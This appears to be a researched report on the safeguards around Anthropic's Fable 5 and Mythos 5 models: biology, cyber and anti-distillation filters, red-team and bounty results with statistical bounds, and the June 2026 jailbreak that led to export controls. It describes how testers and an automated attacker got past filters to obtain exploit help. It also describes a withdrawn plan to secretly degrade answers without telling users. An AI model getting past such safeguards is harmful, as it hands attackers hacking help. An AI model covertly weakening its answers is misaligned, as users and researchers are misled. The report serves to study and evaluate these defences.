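At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 rather than trying to draw such fine distinctions. The next day, Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and triggered a fallback, though Fable 5 soon answered the question normally.

Earlier Claude models had classifiers that blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted this approach because it worried that well-funded groups might use the model for highly dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. A filter that looks for questions about weapons will miss a request that resembles ordinary laboratory research but would help a weapons programme.

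One test illustrates the second reason. Adeno-associated viruses are small viruses that doctors use to carry gene therapies into a patient's cells. Researchers who design them need to know whether the virus's outer shell will still assemble after a change to its genes. Anthropic asked several models to predict this for candidates developed by Dyno Therapeutics. The results were unpublished, so the models could not have remembered them. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models by reasoning alone, without explicit training for the task.

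The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. However, shell assembly is the easiest of the relevant traits to predict, and succeeding at one step of a gene-therapy project falls far short of making a weapon. The test is better evidence that useful and dangerous abilities in biology can develop together without anyone planning it than of how dangerous the model was.

The decision also rested on Anthropic's wider assessment of Mythos 5. Anthropic treated the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to produce known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up an expert team already working on a new weapon.

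Telling good purposes from bad is at least as hard in biology as in hacking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which researchers can only make by growing the microbe they want to protect people from. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked all work with toxins and pathogens would also block a lot of medical research.

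Anthropic temporarily accepted that drawback because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. This was reasonable for customers in other fields, who got the model sooner. Biologists were no worse off, since they could still use Opus 4.8, but they gained almost nothing from the new model in their subject.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, fallbacks to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help students. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, which was by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable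 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Filters that protect against copying

Fable 5 also has a filter against distillation by rivals, who could collect many of its answers and use them to build a model with some of the same abilities but none of the safeguards. When the filter detects what looks like such an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the rival gets a weaker model's answers.

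Unlike a cyberattack, distillation can consist of requests that are each harmless on their own. Asking for the solution to a mathematics problem is not suspicious, but an organisation that asks for a million solutions may be collecting training data. Checking each conversation separately is less effective because the useful evidence is often in the pattern of requests.

Anthropic strengthened this protection over the following months. Help Net Security reports that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to Anthropic's earlier measurements. One technique prevents users from editing the record of Claude's earlier work in a conversation, which distillers had done to make the model reveal its reasoning. A 99% reduction still leaves some data, but it makes collecting enough to train a competitor much harder.

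### The hidden filter on AI development

The most controversial filter applied to people building advanced language models. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might release equally risky models without comparable safeguards. The filter covered work such as building systems that train a model across thousands of chips, or designing those chips. Anthropic said the filter would not affect the vast majority of AI research.

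In the version announced on 9 June, users would not have known when the filter was active or that it was making Fable 5's answers worse. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which said that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model in these cases. Instead, Anthropic would make its answers less effective, and might do so by altering the prompt before it reached the model, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or applying a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose.

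The plan drew immediate criticism. Understanding AI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who found it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities or use it for public-interest research. Lambert also objected that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is not behaving as its users intend.

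Hiding the filter had a practical advantage, but it was a poor choice because the filter was bound to make mistakes. A rival who sees a block knows to try a different wording, while one who gets a plausible but poor answer may waste weeks on it. An innocent researcher flagged by mistake may waste the same weeks, and can't report the error, ask for an exemption or switch to another model without knowing that an error occurred. Even users whom the filter never touches can no longer tell whether a bad answer reflects the limits of the model or a decision by Anthropic.

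Anthropic gave way late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It kept the restriction but replaced the hidden filter with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, like the one for hacking and biology, and revised the system card on 11 June.

By November, Anthropic had also begun using training for this purpose. According to Help Net Security, it limited how much the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 improved at certain kinds of AI research, including designing language models and tuning code for AI chips. Anthropic says the model is about as good as Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related abilities, such as writing software independently, did not suffer. This resembles the earlier attempt to weaken Opus 4.7 at hacking, except that Anthropic named some of the skills and reported a result. Anthropic can lift a filter for a trusted customer, but both 5.2 products use the same model, so the limits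 from training apply to vetted users too.

### How the rules changed

Anthropic first made the cyber filter stricter. The classifier it added before Fable 5's return in July flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic relaxed the rules in later releases, especially for people looking for flaws in their own software.

| Release | Finding flaws in source code | Biology requests | Reported change in interruptions |
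|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | Often blocked | Most go to Opus 4.8 | Fewer than 5% of sessions trigger a fallback |
| Opus 5, 24 July | Allowed | No fallback | Fewer cyber fallbacks than Fable 5 |
| Fable 5, updated 7 August | Often blocked | Everyday questions answered; dual-use research goes to Opus 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Allowed | Dual-use research still blocked | 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity |
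| Fable 5.2, 9 November | Allowed | Most research tasks go to Opus 5 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The most important change was to allow searches for flaws in source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write software. Opus 5 allowed them from the start, and Fable 5.1 did so later. Both models still block requests to write exploits. Anthropic also still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute programs. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary.

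This rule is easier to apply than the original one about how hard a flaw is to find, since a classifier can detect whether the model is reading source code or a binary. But it can block a hospital that wants to check a program it has bought and has only the binary, and it lets an attacker download the source code of any open-source project and search it for flaws. For open-source software, the filter therefore blocks only the exploitation of flaws, not their discovery. Exploitation is the more valuable step to block, because Mythos-class models are much better at it than public models were in spring.

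Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes the 60% drop in false positives partly to the new permission. Fable 5 would have blocked a request to search source code for flaws, but Fable 5.1 allows it. Some interruptions therefore disappeared because Anthropic changed which requests it allows, not because the classifier became more accurate.

Anthropic also tested the filters on samples of real traffic. In one of its tests, a language model picked out the purely defensive conversations from cybersecurity traffic on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it wanted a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. The test is more realistic than one with invented requests, but its results depend on how well the language model recognised defensive work. Fable 5.1's classifiers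 also flagged every example in a separate set of harmful ones, which covered both the prohibited and the high-risk categories.

Fable 5.2 reduced interruptions again. In early testing across three of Anthropic's products, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1, biology blocks by about 40%, and blocks overall by 55%. If these two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity, so programmers and security staff were probably still experiencing most of the interruptions in autumn.

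Help Net Security reports that Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. The drop in blocks can't confirm that, because a more accurate classifier and a more lenient one would both block less. Telling them apart requires tests in which skilled people try to get dangerous help from the model.

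## How the filters were tested and what the tests can show

Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber filters in three ways before launch. It ran hacking tasks without trying to evade the filters, had another AI model attack them, and invited skilled people to try to break through them. Any of these tests can produce a figure close to zero, but that result is much weaker evidence of protection when nobody tried to evade the filters than when experts tried for days.

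Anthropic wrote in the June system card that it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. At launch, it added that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most or all hacking tasks. It wanted any remaining ones to be slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. By that standard, the most useful test results show how long a jailbreak takes and how much help it unlocks.

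### Hacking tasks without evasion

When nobody tried to evade the filters, they flagged nearly every ExploitBench attempt and prevented any progress on the cyber tests that Anthropic charted at launch. For those charts, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's skill did not affect the scores.

Tests like these show whether the filters recognise the subject of a request. If they missed plain requests for ransomware, nobody would need a jailbreak. But the 410 ExploitBench attempts were repeated runs on 41 flaws in one browser engine, so a filter that recognised one task would probably recognise most of the others. Neither result shows whether the filters would recognise a disguised request.

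The later check in which Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example has the same limitation. It could still reveal a fault in a future version, but it can't measure further improvement.

### Attacks by other AI models

Anthropic's automated attacker is a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that tries to make another model complete a short hacking task. It has up to 400 turns and can return to an earlier point in the conversation when the filters block it. The attacker succeeded on 5.4% of tasks against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. It succeeded on 73% against Opus 4.7.

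The attacker and the tasks were the same each time, so the gap is good evidence that Fable 5's filters were much stronger than those on earlier public models. The 5.4% success rate is harder to interpret. Some tasks only required the model to encrypt files on a remote server, which an administrator might do legitimately, so Anthropic did not regard the remaining successes as a sign of serious weakness. But the rate may understate the risk, because the attacker was a weaker model than its target. Anthropic had also trained the filters partly on attacks from its own automated testers, and filters usually do best against attacks that resemble their training examples.

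The result for Opus 4.8 also matters for Fable 5, because the fallback switches a blocked attacker to Opus 4.8, whose filters are much easier to get past. Opus 4.8 is poor at writing browser exploits, which limits the damage, but this does little to prevent simpler attacks that a weaker model can carry out.

Outside researchers ran a broader automated test in June. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes four types of attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The models resisted most attacks, and most of the successful ones were adaptive, meaning they changed in response to the model's behavior. A test that only replays a fixed list of jailbreaks would therefore miss much of the remaining risk. Because the requests covered much more than hacking, the results reflect the models' safety training as well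 as their filters.

Automated attacks are most useful for comparing versions of a filter, because a developer can easily repeat them after every change, which would be impractical with human experts. But a low success rate only shows that those attacks usually failed, and a person may think of one that the automated tests did not include.

### What skilled people managed

Anthropic gave most of its human testers tasks such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware or breaking into a system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. It also distinguished universal jailbreaks from task-specific ones, which are less worrying because an attacker has to start again for each new task.

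The table shows the results that Anthropic published with Fable 5. Several groups attacked Opus 4.8 behind filters very similar to Fable 5's.

| Tester | What they attacked | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
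| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final launch filters | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests; sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days adapting one jailbreak; about five more on another approach | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreak |
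| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Not reported | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final launch filters | 30 public jailbreaks; number of requests not reported | No help with harmful single requests |

At launch, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, the testers were attacking Opus 4.8, though most readers would assume they were attacking Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was a reasonable substitute because it used the same classifier and allowed a large public contest before Fable 5's release. However, each probe works with only one model, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus 4.8.

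The contest, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, also restricted the participants. They could write the model's instructions and use other tools, as long as the tested model did the essential thinking. They could not attack through the programming interface, which real customers can use, and this ruled out heavy automation. They also could not return to an earlier point after a block, although Anthropic's automated attacker could.

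The institute's result is the strongest outside evidence because its staff could attack the final filters however they chose. Within hours, they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single requests about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long attacks reliably. They were still trying to achieve this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against judging the filters' strength by the time it took, because its testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

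The unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests. Its result probably differs from the institute's because it tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, while the institute developed its own. A developer can train filters to recognise public jailbreaks, so blocking them is necessary but is only weak evidence that the filters would block new ones. A capable team with a few days might get past filters that would probably stop a criminal copying a jailbreak from a forum.

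Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on complex, realistic tasks. That statement can still be true, because Trajectory Labs wrote its Firefox exploit with Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. But the exploit makes the statement less reassuring, because Trajectory Labs got past filters very similar to the ones Anthropic launched, and a comparable jailbreak of Fable 5 would give attackers a model that is far better at writing exploits.

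Anthropic concluded that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That fairly describes the difficulty of getting a complete attack out of Fable 5, which no tester had reliably done, but it is too generous for a single harmful answer, which the institute got in only a few hours.

### How much 1,000 clean hours can rule out

A run of failures can't prove that an attack is impossible, but it can limit how often the attack succeeds. Suppose that every hour of testing has the same small probability *p* of producing a universal jailbreak, and that the hours are independent of one another. The probability of *n* hours without a success is then *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this probability to 5%:

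*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

When *p* is small, the solution is close to *−ln(0.05) / n*, or about *3 / n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

For 1,000 hours, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one universal jailbreak every 333 hours. The true rate may be far lower, and the test can't distinguish a filter that fails every 400 hours from one that never fails. If the rate were one every 333 hours, ten people working 40-hour weeks would have about a 70% chance of finding a jailbreak in their first week. They would need only one, because they could reuse it or share it.

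The smaller tests rule out much less. The 2,000 failed submissions in the private contest are compatible with a success rate as high as about one in 670, and 10a Labs' 20 hours of testing are compatible with one success every seven hours. We can't calculate a bound for the unnamed partner's 0% result because Anthropic didn't say how many requests it covered. Zero successes in 100 requests would give an upper bound of 3%, and zero in 10,000 would give 0.03%.

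The public contest produced two task-specific jailbreaks, or one every 500 hours. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 160 hours. Both jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, so these rates can't be applied to the most dangerous tasks.

All these bounds assume independent attempts, but many participants probably tried the same well-known ideas. If ten people tried each idea, the 1,000 hours would contain only 100 hours of distinct effort, and the bound would rise to one success every 33 hours. The attempts were also short, averaging 36 seconds (1,000 hours divided by 100,000 attempts), while Trajectory Labs needed five days just to adapt its Firefox jailbreak to the launch filters. Thousands of brief attempts can't measure how much an attacker's chance of success grows over many hours of learning from failures.

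Dependence can also make the bound too pessimistic. Testers who learn from failures avoid repeating them, so a well-organised team may explore more in 1,000 hours than 1,000 people would in an hour each. The easiest jailbreaks also tend to turn up early. If a thousand hours of varied and competent testing have found no jailbreak, the next thousand are probably less likely to find one than a constant success rate implies.

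Adding different testers' hours together would hide the most important result, which is that the institute's staff made more progress towards a universal jailbreak in a few days than the bounty participants reported in 1,000 hours. Unlike invited testers, real criminals have to avoid detection, because Anthropic can look for attacks in the traffic it keeps. A jailbreak that takes several days to develop gives the company time to notice. The robustness results include several attack times but no figure for how quickly Anthropic detects an attack, so they can't show whether the company would usually notice in time.

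### Results for later versions

Before Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic added a classifier to block the jailbreak that had led to the suspension. It succeeds in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed a known problem, but an attacker would now try a different method.

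Later in July, Anthropic tested the filters on Opus 5. In the system card, Anthropic reports that the automated attacker rarely succeeded and that the filters were about as effective as Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours testing them and completed one task, with a jailbreak that Anthropic did not expect to carry over easily to others. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed 150 times on each task. The testers used an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, though Anthropic was confident that the filters worked much the same way on the final model.

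For Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised its automated test by removing two tasks, adding seven and using a newer model to check for false successes. It therefore retested the older models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The 5.4% result from June is not directly comparable with results from the revised test.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks on four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the records and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that the rules allow. In four of the 11 cases, the testers got a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

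Those four cases are not failures if the filters are meant to stop Fable 5.1 from giving forbidden help. If the filters are meant to stop attackers from gaining anything from Fable 5.1, whether the cases are failures depends on what the second model could have done alone. Anthropic expected less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, but it reported no such comparison. An easy way to make one would be to give the same testers the weaker model for the same number of hours.

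10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 and got nothing it could use in an attack. Gray Swan ran its automated attacker on its own tasks. In 24 scenarios with known flaws, Fable 5.1 identified the flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which the rules allow, but it produced no working exploit. Gray Swan also tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, the true rate of useful answers to harmful questions like these could still be as high as about 3%.

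The later models received far fewer hours of human testing than the 1,000 before Fable 5's launch. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours, but that result is compatible with a rate of one every 25 hours. The filters share a design, so the earlier results are still some evidence about the later models, but Anthropic has changed what the filters allow. The robustness results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also do not include an attempt by the institute to break the filters, although the institute had made the most progress in June and planned to continue.

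Anthropic also changed how it summarized the results. In June it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which it describes as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks on a highly capable model. This standard more closely reflects the harm a jailbreak could do, but it is easier for Anthropic to meet, because a universal jailbreak that took experts a month to find might not count as critical.

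There is less evidence about Fable 5.2's filters. Help Net Security reports that the institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the underlying model before release. Such tests can show how capable or well-behaved the model is, but not how well the filters around it withstand attack. Anthropic itself says that Fable 5.2's filters are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

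The results for hacking may not hold for biology, because the biology filters cover different subjects and have changed separately. A jailbreak test from June would have tested a much broader biology filter than the one customers have used since August.

### Who chose, paid for and published the tests

Anthropic was involved in nearly every result. It wrote the tasks that most testers attempted, rewarded the bounty participants and hired firms such as Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. It also decided which results to publish and, for Fable 5.1, whether a reported break counted.

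The results still have some value even though the testers were paid. Bounty participants earn rewards by breaking the filters, so they have a reason to find problems. A contracted firm has less incentive to embarrass a customer it wants to keep, but Trajectory Labs still reported breaks. Anthropic also published the institute's progress on the day it released Fable 5, even though this made its own safeguards look weaker.

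Control over the tasks and scoring is the bigger concern, because a developer that defines a break narrowly can honestly report that nobody broke its filters. This makes tests in which outsiders choose the tasks valuable. The UK institute was free to choose its tasks, and Gray Swan used its own for Fable 5.1. The unnamed partner also ran an open-ended test, but readers can't judge the partner's expertise or its relationship with Anthropic. The public learned of all these tests through Anthropic, except for the automated study of 7,826 requests.

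These figures can't show how Fable 5 compares with OpenAI's or Google's models. An attack success rate depends on the tasks, the attacker, the number of tries and the definition of success, and developers choose these differently. The institute said its Fable 5 result was not directly comparable with its tests of other models' safeguards. The unnamed partner found Fable 5's filters the most robust it had tested, but the only other models Anthropic named were its own Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

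Outsiders can compare how fully the companies report their tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card's transparency and verifiability with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google. A common format would be more useful if it included the number of attempts, the time spent, the access testers had and every break testers reported, including those the developer rejected.

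### Testing with governments

After the June suspension, Anthropic announced new pre-release testing with the US government and closer work on research and information sharing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a shared standard for the severity of jailbreaks. This could make results from different companies easier to compare, but only if they test in similar ways.

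The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. To use this exception, the developer must foresee no materially different risk, and the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests. The developer must also know of no difference in abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

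An upgraded model could fail these conditions even if its filters were as strong as before. Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, produced full exploits in 98% of attempts on the Firefox test, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. A jailbreak that is just as hard to find therefore gives access to a more dangerous model, so a developer would have to strengthen its filters with each upgrade to keep the risk from rising.

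## The June 2026 bypass of Fable 5 and the dispute over its severity

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it warned that people would probably find ways past some of its filters. Researchers at Amazon had found one by 11 June. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic and the government then argued for more than two weeks about how serious the bypass was.

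### The shutdown and the return

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the bypass before anyone else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

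Amazon's reason for testing the model is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, but the caller gave no further details. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model.

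Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. The order therefore covered many people living there, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut everyone off. Its weaker models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on very shaky legal ground because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

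Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington for talks that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Poireault reports that on 26 June the government allowed some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Many Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

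In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required approval before a release, but an official had already told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

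### Anthropic's case and the government's

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass had given nobody anything new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and by 30 June it had confirmed that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

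Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps, so treating one such gap as grounds for recalling a product would stop almost all new releases.

Officials thought Anthropic was refusing to fix a dangerous product. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way through the barrier between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks rejected the defence that the bypass was minor. He argued that anything that lets people operate a cyberweapon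 is serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as one. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who similarly argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Sacks was right that Anthropic had declined to withdraw the model. His claim that it refused to fix the bypass is weaker, because the fix required a new classifier, which Anthropic trained over roughly two weeks of talks. Anthropic could not have done that in 90 minutes, so its choice on the afternoon of 12 June was whether to switch Fable 5 off. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that pausing access would have been enough to avoid the controls.

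Some press accounts went further and said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can offer. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published in June by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

The bypass may not have been the government's only concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency had lost some trust in Anthropic when the company gave Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond a list the administration had approved. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access, though their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their talks about the bypass.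 To the extent that these concerns drove the decision, showing that the bypass was harmless could not have changed it.

### What outside experts thought

Most of the security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. The company had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work of the kind it was built for, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories feared that developers would start removing abilities that defenders rely on.

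Moussouris was working at Anthropic's request, so her view alone might not persuade a sceptic. But Stamos, who had spoken with the technical staff involved, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. That is roughly true of finding flaws but goes too far on exploiting them. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 was about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to write a full exploit. This makes Amazon's concern easier to understand. People familiar with the concern told Axios that it centred on the bypass allowing Fable 5 to write proofs of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw). One easy demonstration is not evidence that Fable 5 would have written a hard one, but exploit writing is the skill with which it could do the most damage.

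Jassy apparently didn't think the problem was unique to Anthropic either. Anthropic took the abilities of rival models as a reason to treat the bypass as minor, while Jassy took them as a sign that all the models posed a danger.

### When has a safeguard failed?

Much of the disagreement is about when a safeguard has failed. One view is that it fails whenever it lets through something its developer set it to block. Microsoft's definition, as Kumari gives it in *Explained*, is close to this: a jailbreak is any technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, and the consequences depend on what those safeguards were for. The other view is that a safeguard fails only when the user gains something unavailable elsewhere.

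Fable 5's filters failed by the first standard. Anthropic places the behaviour within its safety margin, but it had set the filters to block requests in that margin too. The exploit demonstration is harder to place in the margin, because the rules Anthropic published in July put exploit development in a higher-risk category. Nobody has shown that the filters failed by the second standard, since much weaker models could produce the same results.

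Anthropic illustrates the difference between the two answers with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and gotten it to find the flaw when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as severe. If someone did the same today, when every scanner detects the flaw, Anthropic would give the jailbreak its lowest rating, even though the model's output would be identical.

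By the first standard, the two cases are equally bad. That is useful to the engineers who maintain the filter, because they have the same gap to close in either year, but it would be a poor reason to recall a model today, when an attacker could run a scanner instead. The standard also makes failure depend on what the developer chooses to block, so a cautious company that blocks many harmless requests would record more failures than a careless one that blocks few. Anthropic changed what it blocked in September, when it began letting Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws for any customer who asked. Most of what the Amazon researchers had obtained through a bypass was then available without one.

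The second standard measures harm sensibly in both years, but it covers only what the model produced on one occasion, and an attacker who learns the technique can use it again. Someone who can make a model find Log4Shell might use the same method to find an unknown flaw. Responsible researchers also have good reason to demonstrate a bypass on flaws that are already public, since this puts nobody at risk. Assessors who looked only at the output would count every such demonstration as harmless.

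Anthropic's defence has this weakness. The company compared models on the flaws in Amazon's report, which were known and fairly simple, so weaker models found them too, as one would expect. A more informative test would apply the bypass to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, such as difficult browser exploits. Anthropic has not published such a test, and the officials who ordered the shutdown have not published evidence that the bypass would have worked on those tasks.

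Both standards are useful, but for different decisions. Any gap is a reason to repair a filter. Cutting off hundreds of millions of users is much more drastic, and the government should have required evidence that attackers would gain something, but no such evidence has become public.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The five levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

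| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How hard is it to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
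| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody could fix it soon, or if an attacker could combine it with another jailbreak. A rating can still fall over time, because an assessor who rates the Log4Shell jailbreak today starts again with today's tools as the baseline.

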